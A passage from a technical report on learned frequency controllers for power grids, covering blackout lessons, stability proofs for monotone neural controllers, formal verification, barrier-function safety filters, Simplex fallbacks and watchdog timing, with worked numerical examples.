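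Both countries lost all their demand, so load shedding did not stop the collapse. Load shedding is designed to correct a shortage of power, which was not the original problem. In general, disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power.

A controller that measures only frequency can't detect a voltage problem until generators start to disconnect. By then, it may have to correct one loss after another, each larger than the response available. Adding voltage to the controller's inputs would help only if the training simulator also represents voltage, which the swing equation does not. Even then, a battery controller could not make up for the missing voltage control across a whole country. The time budget in the worked example doesn't apply to this kind of failure because it covers only one known loss on an otherwise working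 grid.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) makes recommendations on security and coordination. For a learned frequency controller, the most relevant precautions are to define the voltage range in which it may operate and to test what it does when nearby generators disconnect because the voltage is too high.

### Data centres that disconnect together

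The events in California, South Australia, Britain and Iberia all removed generation. Large data centres can cause the opposite problem, because their protection systems can disconnect them from the grid and leave it with too much power. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data centres removed 3 GW of demand within seconds in 2026 from the PJM grid, which covers much of the eastern United States. NERC had investigated a similar event in 2024.

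By NERC's earlier figure, the Eastern grid's frequency settles about 0.05 Hz lower for each 1,000 MW of generation lost. If the grid responds equally to lost demand, losing 3,000 MW of demand would make the frequency settle about 0.15 Hz higher. A smaller grid would have much less time to respond. In the worked example, frequency would rise at 0.75 Hz per second and pass Britain's upper limit of 50.5 Hz in about two-thirds of a second.

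NERC responded to several such disconnections on the Eastern and Texas grids with a Level 3 alert in 2026. Arnowa's *NERC’s Rare Level 3 Alert Highlights Growing Operational Strain* (2026) says the alert requires grid operators and transmission companies to act on the risk from large computing loads, with measures including better modelling, monitoring, communication and analysis of disturbances. Arnowa sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Savalia also expects mandatory rules on keeping data centres connected through disturbances.

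Many of these data centres run AI systems, but they are electricity customers, so their disconnections are not evidence that an AI controller has failed. The disconnections matter to learned controllers because older training data contain few or no such events. Justin and Paternain trained their load-shedding agent on short circuits, and Karacelebi and Cremer simulated losses of generation.

An ordinary droop rule handles a rise in frequency by following the same line in the other direction. A neural network trained only on falling frequency is not guaranteed to respond correctly to a rise, and might discharge a battery when it should charge it. The plant also needs to keep room in the battery for charging. When the data centres reconnect, their demand can cause a second disturbance in the opposite direction.

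To train a controller for these events, engineers need models of how a data centre's power supplies react to a voltage dip, including when they disconnect and when they reconnect. The South Australian failure shows that leaving a single setting out of such a model can have large consequences.

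## Proving that a learned controller keeps frequency stable

A stability proof covers every state of the grid within some region, including states that no test reached, whereas simulation covers only the disturbances that engineers thought to run. But the proof is about equations, so an assessor needs to know what it guarantees and where the equations differ from the grid. All the performance figures in this section come from simulation.

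### A quantity that can only fall

A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it must end up at the bottom. Nobody has to calculate its path to know this. A Lyapunov function lets engineers reason the same way about other systems. Its value is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path the system can take. Finding such a function proves that the system returns to its resting point.

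The swing equation gives a simple example. Let x be the frequency deviation in hertz, which is negative after a loss of power P. Governors and frequency-sensitive demand respond in proportion to x, with strength D. The learned controller cuts an inverter's output by u(x), so a negative u means that the inverter adds power. With M standing for 2E ÷ f₀,

M × dx/dt = −P − Dx − u(x)

Frequency settles at the value x* that makes the right-hand side zero. Subtracting that condition leaves

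M × dx/dt = −D(x − x*) − [u(x) − u(x*)]

Now take V = ½M(x − x*)², which resembles kinetic energy. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −D(x − x*)² − (x − x*)[u(x) − u(x*)]

The first term always lowers V. If u rises with frequency, then u(x) − u(x*) has the same sign as x − x*, so their product is never negative and the second term cannot raise V. The curve of u can be straight, bent or almost flat in places, as long as it never slopes downwards.

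The first term alone equals −(2D ÷ M) × V, so the distance from x* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dt/M), a property called exponential stability.

### The same argument on a network

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, extended this argument to a grid with many machines. At each bus i,

Mᵢ × dxᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢxᵢ − uᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

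Here pᵢ is the scheduled generation at the bus minus its demand, θᵢ is the phase angle of its voltage, and Bᵢⱼ is the strength of the line between buses i and j. The last term is the power flowing out over the lines. The proof has three steps:

1. There is only one resting frequency. The model's lines lose no power, so the flows cancel when all the buses are added together. This leaves Σpᵢ = Σuᵢ(x*) + x*ΣDᵢ. The right-hand side rises with x*, so only one value of x* can satisfy it.
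2. A suitable V exists. It adds up the machines' kinetic energy and the energy in the lines, which behave like stretched springs. It also includes a small extra term, because friction-like losses vanish at any instant when every bus is at x* but the angles are still wrong. V is positive as long as the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees.
3. V falls. When every uᵢ rises with frequency, dV/dt ≤ −cV for some positive number c, so the grid is exponentially stable.

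The guarantee doesn't depend on the values of M, D or B, or on the layout of the lines. A curve trained on one grid would also keep another stable, although it might not perform well there. Each inverter needs only its own frequency measurement, and any number of inverters can act together if every curve rises.

Cui and colleagues claim stability for every starting state in which connected angles differ by less than 90 degrees. This claim is probably too broad, because V is certain to fall only while the grid stays inside that region, and machines that start at very different speeds could swing past 90 degrees. The usual remedy is to claim stability only for starting states where V is below its lowest value on the region's edge, since V would have to rise for the grid to leave the region.

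The proof covers only a fixed curve with frequency as its single input. It doesn't apply to controllers that also use RoCoF, battery charge or line flows, though using these inputs was much of the appeal of a learned controller.

### Building a neural network that can't slope downwards

Training could penalise a downward slope, but a penalty doesn't rule one out. Cui and colleagues instead construct the neural network so that every possible set of weights gives a rising curve. It uses a simple unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. For frequencies above nominal, the curve is

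f(x) = q₁ max(x, 0) + q₂ max(x + b₂, 0) + q₃ max(x + b₃, 0) + …

Each unit switches on at a higher frequency than the one before. The slope at any point is the sum of the weights q that have switched on so far, so the curve never falls if every running total is zero or more. The individual weights can be negative. The learned battery curve from the earlier example, in megawatts and written for a rise in frequency, is

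f(x) = 50 max(x, 0) + 425 max(x − 0.1, 0) − 475 max(x − 0.3, 0)

Its slopes are 50, then 475, then zero once the battery reaches 100 MW. The training program adjusts non-negative slopes and calculates the weights from them, so the weights always satisfy the rule. A mirror-image set of units handles low frequency. With enough units, the construction can approximate any smooth rising curve through zero as closely as desired.

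Cui and colleagues trained their controller by simulating disturbances in steps of 0.01 seconds and calculating how each weight affected the total loss, which combined the largest frequency deviation with control effort. Each run covered only 2 seconds, but frequency in the 100 GW·s worked example takes 4.67 seconds to reach its nadir, so an engineer working on a similar grid would need longer runs.

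They tested the result on a 39-bus grid with ten generators and 30% of its power coming from solar or wind. The simulator modelled generators and inverters in more detail than the proof does. After a large increase in load at one bus, the learned curves and an optimised droop line gave similar maximum deviations, but the learned curves used much less power. Over many random load changes, the quantity being minimised averaged about 13% higher with the droop line. Part of the improvement was therefore in control effort and wear rather than in how far frequency fell. A neural network without the rising-curve rule appeared to train successfully but then caused large oscillations.

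### Relying on nearby generators

Alduaij, Weng and Li, in *Beyond Monotonic Droop*, argue that the rising-curve rule is stricter than it needs to be. The formula for dV/dt already contains a stabilising term, D, which comes mostly from the governors of conventional generators. An inverter's curve could slope downwards if the generator at the same bus more than made up for it. Their condition is that

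u(x) + αDx must rise with x

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of D that the design relies on. Setting α to zero gives back the original rule.

The relaxed design is meant to waste less renewable power. When frequency is slightly high, a solar plant can keep producing, or even produce more, while the generator cuts back. On the 39-bus grid, with α at 0.6, the design wasted 15% less renewable power on average after small drops in load, and up to 50% less. Alduaij and colleagues also report an improvement of about 37% in the training score, but that percentage means little because it compares −0.8 with −1.1 on a scale with no natural zero.

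In large disturbances, frequency deviated by about 0.09 Hz under both designs. In smaller disturbances, deviations were larger under the relaxed design than under the other, but they stayed within 0.04 Hz.

The stability argument also assumes that the generator can respond. Suppose D is 200 MW per hertz, all of it from a governor, and the inverter's curve slopes downwards at 120 MW per hertz. If frequency is 0.3 Hz low, the generator adds 60 MW and the inverter cuts its output by 36 MW, for a net gain of 24 MW. If the generator is already at full output, it adds nothing, and the inverter makes the shortage 36 MW worse. Alduaij and colleagues included generator limits in the simulations but not in the design. A governor may also take about a second to add any power, and during that time the inverter worsens the shortage with nothing to offset it.

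They also argue that the enlarged set of curves contains the best possible controller, but this assumes an ideal controller that immediately stops any deviation from growing. No controller can do that after a power station trips, so the assumption fails in the seconds before the nadir. The original rule is the safer choice for correcting a loss of generation, and there is little evidence that it has any disadvantage.

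### Secondary control as an optimisation

A droop curve leaves frequency below nominal, and secondary control has to bring it back. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) design a controller to restore nominal frequency at the lowest total generating cost. They write this goal as an optimisation problem, which the controller solves continuously while the grid runs.

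The method works rather like a market. Each bus has an internal price for power, which changes while supply and demand don't match. Each generator adjusts its output according to the price, its own cost and the local frequency, and neighbouring buses exchange prices. The design is called primal-dual because it adjusts the outputs (the primal variables) and the prices (the dual variables) together. The swing equation has the same form as some of these adjustments, so the grid's own physics carries out part of the calculation.

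Each generator's output is u = f(s), where s is an internal signal and f, the only learned part, is a neural network built with stacked ReLUs. If f is strictly increasing and passes through zero, the grid reaches nominal frequency at the lowest cost from any starting point. Beyond those two conditions, the shape of f affects only how the grid gets there.

The proof of this result uses a linearised grid model, in which line flows are proportional to angle differences. The proof guarantees that frequency will return to nominal, but not how quickly. Yu and colleagues call exponential stability "potential" because it would require infinitely long training runs and a score that converges.

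They compared the learned version with a linear version of the same controller on the 39-bus grid:

| | Learned | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 4.4 s | 7.1 s |
| Largest frequency deviation, in the paper's units | 0.168 | 0.180 |
| Control cost | 123.3 | 133.8 |

Both recovery times are very short for secondary control. A real AGC program might receive only one or two sets of readings before the simulated recovery ended, but the model assumes continuous signals with no delay.

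The controller also needs the size of the disturbance, which nobody can measure directly. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating it from inertia, damping and RoCoF. But a phase step from a distant line fault distorts RoCoF, so the fault could look like a large loss of power.

### Copying an optimiser on a microgrid

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* aims to keep a microgrid stable and its frequency above a limit. An optimisation program that is given the disturbance in advance finds the least wind turbine support that keeps frequency above the limit. A neural network is then trained to copy the program's output without being given the disturbance. It receives the local generator's speed, mechanical power and governor position, along with the turbine's rotor speed, and has to infer the size of the disturbance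 from how they change.

The stability condition allows for several inputs. Each unit in the neural network has a curved response that lies between two straight lines through zero. The proof allows each unit's response to be anything between those lines and treats the rest of the system as linear. It succeeds if a matrix P can be found such that V = xᵀPx, where x is now the list of measured states, falls at every time step for all such responses. This test is cautious, because it rejects some neural networks that would be stable.

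Training alternates between copying the examples and meeting this condition, and stops when the weights from the two steps nearly match. An engineer should check the condition again with the final weights, because they may not meet it exactly.

The test was a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. After a 0.75 MW imbalance, frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the chosen limit, when one turbine used it. A second controller at another bus also worked without communicating with the first.

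The title's "performance-guaranteed" is too strong. The stability condition covers only a simplified linear model with one generator and one turbine, and the paper does not prove that frequency stays above the limit. That depends on how well the neural network copies its examples, and in the simplified model small copying errors sometimes took frequency slightly below the limit. The paper suggests setting the limit more cautiously, which is sensible. It also argues that such brief dips rarely trigger load shedding because relays wait before they trip, but this depends on the grid, since the relays in South Australia acted within a quarter of a second.

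### Checking a finished neural network

Engineers can also train a neural network without any of these restrictions and check it afterwards. Formal verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a region. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) describes this as finding the worst output over the region and comparing it with a required value. Finding the exact worst case is usually slow, so a verifier calculates a bound that the output cannot go beyond.

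Suppose an approver wants proof that the battery moves its power by at least 40 MW for every deviation between 0.2 and 0.5 Hz. A simple verifier finds the lowest possible value of each term in the battery curve's formula separately, then adds them. Over this range, the lowest values are 10, 42.5 and −95 MW, which add up to −42.5 MW. This bound is too low to prove the 40 MW requirement because it combines values that don't occur at the same deviation.

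The verifier then splits the range into deviations of 0.2–0.3, 0.3–0.4 and 0.4–0.5 Hz and recomputes the bound for each. The lower bound is 52.5 MW in all three, so the property holds for every deviation in the range. Splitting the region wherever the bound is inconclusive is called branch and bound.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for much larger calculations. The tool replaces each curved step with straight lines above and below it, which usually gives tighter bounds than treating each term separately. It can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. It can also combine the controller, the grid equations and V in one calculation, so it can check directly whether V falls throughout a region. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

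V cannot fall at the resting point, so the check allows a small tolerance there. Passing the check shows that the grid comes close to the resting point, but not necessarily that it reaches it.

Scale is the main difficulty. Li and colleagues illustrate the stability check on a system with two state variables, but a ten-generator grid has about twenty, an angle and a frequency for each machine. Dividing each variable's range into four would give about a trillion subregions. Real tools split only where they need to, but the number of subregions can still grow very quickly. Exact methods are even more limited. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that in power systems they typically handle only moderately sized neural networks with linear constraints. Bound propagation scales better. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*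 (2025), it handled significantly larger neural networks than older tools did when checking functions that keep a system within set limits.

Verifying a frequency controller on its own is more realistic than verifying the whole grid. An engineer could ask for proof that a battery never charges when frequency is below 49.8 Hz, whatever the charge level, RoCoF reading or line flows. This check involves only a handful of inputs, which is few enough for a verifier to handle but too many for engineers to store the approved response as a curve. Such a proof would not show that the grid is stable.

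### Where a real disturbance breaks the assumptions

The four stability proofs make different assumptions:

| | Rising curve | Relaxed curve | Primal-dual | Imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model | Nonlinear, constant voltage, no line losses | Same | Linearised | Linearised, one generator and one turbine |
| Measurements | Local frequency | Local frequency | Frequency, RoCoF and neighbours' prices | Generator and turbine states |
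| Measurement or signal delay | None | None | None | None, though engine and governor lags are included |
| Power limits | Included for inverters | Included for inverters, not generators | None | Not in the stability condition |
| Loss of a line | Allowed if a resting point remains | Same | Controller's line data becomes outdated | Not covered |

The assumption of constant voltage fails most seriously, because none of the four models can represent the voltage dips in South Australia or the high voltage in the Iberian blackout. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) relies less on a detailed grid model. Its tests begin with a short circuit so severe that the grid would not recover by itself, and they include measurement filters and the inverter's inner controls. But its test grids are small, and the controller needs the phase angle as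 well as the frequency.

Cui and colleagues checked measurement errors in simulation. The inverter's reading was slightly distorted during sharp spikes but always had the same sign as the true deviation, and they argue that the matching sign preserves stability. But given the false readings from the storm of January 2017, the learned curve would have made the battery swing between full discharge and full charge, even though the curve satisfied the rising-curve rule. Once the readings are accurate again, the proof applies from whatever state the grid is in by then.

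They also found that solar and wind plants followed their set-points with almost no delay. But if a real plant takes half a second to respond, a rising curve can still cause oscillations. Suppose thirty of the 100 MW batteries in the 100 GW·s worked example operate on the steep part of the learned curve. Together they respond at 14.25 GW per hertz. Ignoring damping, the crossover frequency is 14.25 ÷ 4 = 3.6 radians per second and the delay margin is 0.44 seconds, slightly less than the half-second delay. Frequency would oscillate even though every battery obeyed the rule. A limit on the total slope, based on the longest delay, would prevent this.

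Power limits weaken the rising-curve proof less. The curve is flat where a battery is at full output, which the rule allows, and an empty battery's curve is flat at zero. The grid remains stable in the model but settles at a lower frequency.

In principle, the rising-curve proof also covers the loss of a line, because it holds for any connected layout. The new layout must have a resting point, and the grid must be close enough to reach it. South Australia had too little generation and too little time to recover once its main link disconnected.

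### A stable grid can still shed load

An inverter that never responds satisfies the rising-curve rule, because a flat line at zero doesn't slope downwards. If the grid in the worked example loses 1 GW and only demand responds, falling by 0.6 GW per hertz, frequency settles 1.67 Hz low, at 48.33 Hz. The grid is exponentially stable at that frequency according to the equations, even though it is about half a hertz below the level at which Britain starts disconnecting customers.

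In an early test for *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, a linear controller trained without a stability condition kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then swung more and more widely. The controller would have passed a short simulation that stopped after the nadir.

In the one-machine model, V also limits how low the nadir can be. Frequency starts at nominal, a distance |x*| from where it will settle. Because V never rises, frequency can never be further than |x*| from that settling point, so its deviation from nominal can't exceed 2|x*|. If the combined response of a 50 Hz grid is 2.5 GW per hertz, a 1 GW loss makes frequency settle 0.4 Hz low, and it cannot fall below 49.2 Hz on the way.

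This bound assumes that the response follows frequency instantly, so frequency can fall below it if the response is late. An approver should therefore ask for both a stability proof that includes a limit on delay and a nadir calculated with the plant's slowest measured response.

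## Limiting the controller while it runs

A stability proof doesn't protect against a frozen sensor, a late command or a grid that behaves differently from the proof's equations, so engineers can add safeguards that act while the learned controller is running. A safety filter changes individual commands that would break a limit, and a fallback controller takes over when the learned one is no longer trustworthy. The evidence in this section comes from simulation, apart from laboratory tests on one small converter.

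### A barrier for frequency

A control barrier function h is a number calculated from the state of the grid. It is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For a lower limit on frequency, h can simply be the distance to the limit:

h = f − f_min

To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave the controller at least one permitted command, in every safe state, that achieves

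dh/dt ≥ −a × h

where a is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and frequency may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the limit, so a grid that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality stays safe. A Lyapunov function has to keep falling towards a resting point, whereas h can rise and fall freely within this rule.

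Take 49.2 Hz as the limit, which is Britain's largest permitted momentary deviation, and set a to 0.5 per second. In the worked example, with 1 GW lost and 100 GW·s stored, the swing equation turns the inequality into a minimum response:

R ≥ 1 − 2 × (f − 49.2), in GW

The minimum is zero at 49.7 Hz, 0.6 GW at 49.4 Hz and the full 1 GW at 49.2 Hz. At each time step, the safety filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the command u that minimises (u − learned command)² while satisfying the inequality and the plant's power limits. At 49.4 Hz, the filter leaves a learned command of 0.7 GW unchanged. If the learned controller commands 0.4 GW, or commands the batteries to charge, the filter raises the output to 0.6 GW.

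This simple version assumes that power can change instantly. Suppose the learned controller does nothing and the filter first intervenes at 49.7 Hz, 1.2 seconds after the loss. The inequality then requires the response to grow by 0.5 GW per second, but the response in the example grows by only 0.24 GW per second. Frequency falls to about 49.18 Hz, just below the limit. If the grid stores 75 GW·s but the engineer assumed 100, frequency falls to about 49.0 Hz. Lowering a to 0.4 makes the filter intervene earlier, at about 49.83 Hz. If the assumed inertia is correct, the lowest frequency is then 49.30 Hz, but the filter also overrides the learned controller during much smaller disturbances.

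The filter in this example also needs a measure of how much generation the grid has lost. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) use RoCoF instead in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*. Their ideal filter solves one optimisation problem for the whole grid, which would need a central computer with current data on every load and generator. They replace it with a small calculation in each inverter. The inverter follows its ordinary droop line and adds a correction, which grows while frequency is falling faster than the inequality allows and then shrinks back towards zero.

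The local calculation lags behind the ideal one, so frequency can cross the limit. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derive bounds on the overshoot that depend on the filter's response time, how fast loads change, and measurement errors. RoCoF errors have a large effect on the correction. With *a* at 0.5 per second, an error of 0.1 Hz per second affects it as much as a frequency error of 0.2 Hz. Because calculating RoCoF amplifies noise, *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) recommends designing the measurement and the filter together. It also suggests a barrier filter for secondary control, to change AGC commands that would otherwise overload a transmission line.

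### When no command is good enough

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) presents a filter for more detailed grid models that include voltage. The filter adjusts the set-points of generators' governors and voltage controls. A governor command affects RoCoF only after the turbine's power changes, which takes time. The paper therefore applies the barrier inequality in several stages to account for this lag.

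The actuators' limited power can leave the filter with no permissible command. The paper gives an exact test for any single limit, which is to set every actuator to whichever end of its range helps most and check whether the inequality holds. In the worked example at 49.4 Hz, the total response has to be at least 0.6 GW. If other devices are supplying 0.2 GW and the batteries can add only 0.3 GW, the total can't exceed 0.5 GW, so no command is sufficient. When there are several limits, each may pass the test on its own even though no command satisfies them all.

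To produce a command anyway, the filter minimises

(change in command)² + κ × (shortfall)²

where the shortfall is how far the command misses the inequality, and κ sets how heavily to penalise it. The guarantee of safety holds only when the shortfall is zero.

In the test most relevant to frequency control, one of four generators tripped, and frequency moved more than 0.5 Hz from nominal with or without the filter. On a 60 Hz grid, the reported figures correspond to largest deviations of about 0.66 Hz without the filter and 0.62 Hz with it.

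Even that small improvement is doubtful. In a similar test on a 39-bus grid, the generators' governors kept frequency within the limit and the filter issued no commands. Yet the reported figures correspond to deviations of 0.25 Hz without the filter and 0.09 Hz with it. An idle filter can't have caused that difference, so either the two runs differed in some other way or the figures contain a mistake.

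The voltage results are more convincing. When load on the 39-bus grid rose by 20% in two seconds, the simulation without the filter collapsed after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the simulation ran to the end, although some voltages went outside their limits. The filter's calculation took up to 87 milliseconds (ms) in that case, more than four times its 20 ms time step. It never took more than 2 ms in the frequency tests, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle for frequency control. Grid size might be an obstacle, because preparing the equations for a 140-bus grid with the more complex voltage limits did not finish in a practical time.

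Albustami and colleagues also used reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state the grid could reach. They proved that frequency on the 39-bus grid would stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal during a 2% rise in load, a mild disturbance, with a small allowance for forecast error. The method can't certify the four-generator trip because it requires a permissible command to exist at every moment.

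### Moving commands into a stable region

A battery's converter has a different kind of limit. Its fast internal controls can interact with the grid's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) and make the current oscillate. Whether this happens depends on the converter's voltage and current, and a grid operator often lacks the manufacturer's details needed to calculate the boundary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, learned the boundary from data and used it to restrict an RL controller that supports grid frequency:

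1. They applied small disturbances at 1 to 100 Hz to a converter model at many combinations of voltage and current.
2. One neural network learned to predict the converter's impedance, and a standard stability test used the impedance to label each combination stable or unstable.
3. A second network learned the labels. It was 99.64% accurate on validation data.
4. In operation, the second network checks each command. If it classifies the resulting voltage and current as unstable, a projection layer searches for the nearest stable combination and changes the command to match.

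The projection layer samples points in several directions at a chosen distance from the unstable point. If it finds a stable point, it tries a shorter distance, and otherwise a longer one. In one example, the layer cut the current that carries active power from 18.0 to 13.1 amperes, so the converter supplied about 27% less power to support frequency.

In a simulation of 50 load disturbances, the largest frequency deviation was 0.734 Hz without the battery, 0.402 Hz with a learned controller that had no projection, and 0.437 Hz with projection. Liu and colleagues argue that the additional deviation of about 0.035 Hz is worth accepting because the controller would make the converter unstable without projection.

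The next test used a real laboratory converter connected to a programmable power source that imitated the grid. At each of four voltages, the original command produced distorted, oscillating currents, while the projected command produced steady ones. This is good evidence that the danger is real and that projection removed it at those four voltages. The experiments did not test the complete controller during a frequency disturbance.

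The paper's claim of "100% converter-grid interaction stability without violations" is true only of the learned region. At 99.64% accuracy, the network misclassified about one validation point in 280. The error rate in use could be higher, because the projection moves each unstable command to the nearest point that the network accepts. That point is usually close to the boundary, where classification errors are most likely. A similar problem affected the load-shedding agent that Justin and Paternain trained against a classifier. The controller's reward adds to the problem because it depends only on frequency, so training doesn't penalise the controller for relying on the projection.

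The sampling is also unclear because the paper reports 18,081 samples, but its stated ranges and step sizes give a different total. As described, the search can change the voltage, which the battery's controller doesn't directly set, so an engineer should recheck the final command at the measured voltage.

The real boundary can also move, because it depends on the grid's impedance. That impedance changes when a line trips, and a line trip may also start the disturbance that requires fast support. If the network still classifies a command as stable when it no longer is, the projection leaves the command unchanged and the current oscillates. Engineers could require a wider safety margin and learn separate regions for the most likely line outages. They would still need a detector that measures current oscillations directly and reduces the battery's power without relying on the network.

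### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture can take control away from the learned controller altogether. It adds a simpler, verified fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between the two controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't need all the learned controller's functions. For a battery, the fallback could be ordinary droop control.

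The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still recover the system. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision module for a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid. The learned controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback was a droop controller. They had to keep voltage, not frequency, within 3% of its set value. Every 3.2 ms, the decision module predicts the value of the barrier function one step ahead under the learned controller's command, then subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over.

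In a test with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the switch happened about three steps before the voltage would have passed its limit. Damare and colleagues also searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which a small change to the inputs would make the neural network fail. They found five to eight, depending on the microgrid's configuration. All led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with switching.

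Three steps last about 9 ms, which is enough only because the simulated inverter responds almost at once. A frequency controller's decision module has to account for the fallback's delay and ramp. In the worked example, a fallback that ramps in 5 seconds can keep frequency above 48.8 Hz if it starts within 2.7 seconds of the loss, by which time frequency has fallen to 49.32 Hz. One that ramps in 10 seconds has to start within about 0.6 seconds, at 49.84 Hz. By Bell's figures, Britain's frequency is below 49.85 Hz for about nine minutes a day on average, so the slower fallback would take over too often for the learned controller to be of much use.

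Where each part runs also matters. The neural network ran on a computer outside the university campus, and a round trip to it took 4.34 ms, longer than the control period. The decision module and the fallback ran inside the simulator, so they didn't depend on that link. A battery plant should likewise keep its decision module and fallback next to the inverters.

Some designs relax the requirement for a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces proof in advance with checks during operation, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. Frequency control has little need for this, because droop is simple enough to verify.

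### Timing the handover

If the learned controller stops sending its regular messages, the watchdog timer activates the fallback after a set timeout. Suppose the timeout is 0.8 seconds, the switchover takes 0.2 seconds, and the controller stops at the worst moment, just as the response is due to start. The response then starts 1.5 seconds after the loss instead of 0.5, which lowers the nadir by 0.25 Hz, to about 49.10 Hz.

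| Case | Extra delay | Time to ramp to 1.2 GW | Nadir |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malfunction | None | 5 s | 49.35 Hz |
| Timeout of 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 5 s | 49.23 Hz |
| Timeout of 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 5 s | 49.10 Hz |
| Slow fallback, already in charge | None | 10 s | 48.83 Hz |
| Timeout of 0.8 s and slow fallback | 1.0 s | 10 s | 48.58 Hz |

In the last case, frequency passes 48.8 Hz about 6 seconds after the loss and relays disconnect customers. The slow ramp does about twice as much harm as the handover, so testing only how quickly the switch operates would miss the larger problem.

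These figures assume that the learned controller commands the entire response. If it runs only the 0.3 GW of batteries from the earlier example, a one-second handover with the normal ramp lowers the nadir to about 49.30 Hz. However, a one-second delay uses the whole time budget when the grid stores 75 GW·s, and exceeds the 0.8-second budget at 100 GW·s if frequency starts at 49.85 Hz and must stay above 49.0 Hz.

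A shorter timeout helps, but it makes needless switching more likely. If the controller runs every 0.1 seconds, a 0.8-second timeout tolerates several missed messages, while a 0.15-second timeout reacts to a single one. Each switch can also cause a jump in power unless the fallback starts from the plant's present output.

Repeated switching is worse, because the two controllers can keep disturbing each other. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design stays in control permanently after a switch. Their version can hand control back to the neural network, which it retrains in the meantime. Damare and colleagues do the same, but hand control back only when the barrier function is likely to stay positive for a chosen number of steps. In their tests, the fallback was in control for an average of 7 to 19 steps, or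 at most about 0.06 seconds.

Returning control to the machine-learning controller that quickly is unsuitable for a frequency disturbance that lasts minutes. The fallback should stay in charge until frequency has recovered and staff know why the switch happened. Retraining during operation is also a bad idea on a public grid, because nobody would have approved the retrained controller.

Load-shedding relays are the last safeguard. They need their own frequency measurement and power supply, and settings that the learned system cannot change. In the slow-fallback case, the grid is still about 0.46 GW short when frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, so the relays would have to remove at least that much demand to stop the fall immediately. They should be set to disconnect well over that amount, because in August 2019 demand on Britain's transmission grid fell by much less than the relays disconnected. The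 relays do not act when frequency is too high, so the plant needs a separate limit that stops batteries discharging in that case.

### Shared sensors and empty batteries

If the controller and the filter share a frequency sensor and it freezes at 50.00 Hz, the barrier function stays at its normal value and the filter leaves every command unchanged. The decision module would have the same problem, and the watchdog would not trip because it would still be receiving messages. At least one safeguard therefore needs its own sensor.

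Phase steps affect every instrument near the fault, so a second sensor doesn't solve the problem. A 10-degree step can give a false RoCoF of 2.8 Hz per second if the software compares successive 100 ms windows. In the worked example, a filter that estimates the shortage from RoCoF would calculate a loss of about 11 GW and command full discharge, even if the learned controller had correctly ignored the reading. The filter therefore needs the same protection against phase steps as the learned controller.

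A safeguard that acts through a battery stops working when the battery is empty. No command from the filter would help, and switching to droop doesn't recharge the battery. A second barrier function could keep energy in reserve, but during a long disturbance it would require the battery to stop discharging while the barrier function for frequency required it to continue. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority. They also need to set up the filter to use the power actually available, not the battery's rating, and arrange for other plant to cover the difference.

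### How much performance to give up

A well-designed safeguard can limit a controller with little loss of performance. In one configuration that Damare and colleagues tested, the neural network brought voltage to its target in 68 ms on average, against 102 ms for droop. The decision module never switched to the fallback in those ordinary runs, so the microgrid kept the full benefit of the faster response. Training had heavily penalised the network for commands that would trigger a switch. In the study by Liu and colleagues, projection increased the largest frequency deviation by about 9%, but the deviation was still about 40% smaller than without the battery.

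For a frequency controller, the best compromise is probably to keep droop always running and limit the learned correction, as suggested earlier, to 0.1 GW in the worked example. If the learned part stops, droop is already acting, so there is no one-second handover. Such a low limit loses much of the possible improvement, but engineers could raise it later if operating records show that the safeguards intervene rarely and correctly.

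## Testing the controller on unfamiliar disturbances

A grid may have only a few large disturbances a year, so operating experience with a learned controller builds up slowly. Most of the early evidence therefore has to come from tests, which need to include conditions missing from training. Most results in this section come from simulation. The hardware tests used laboratory equipment, and none put a learned controller in charge of a public grid's frequency.

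### Five stages from simulation to full authority
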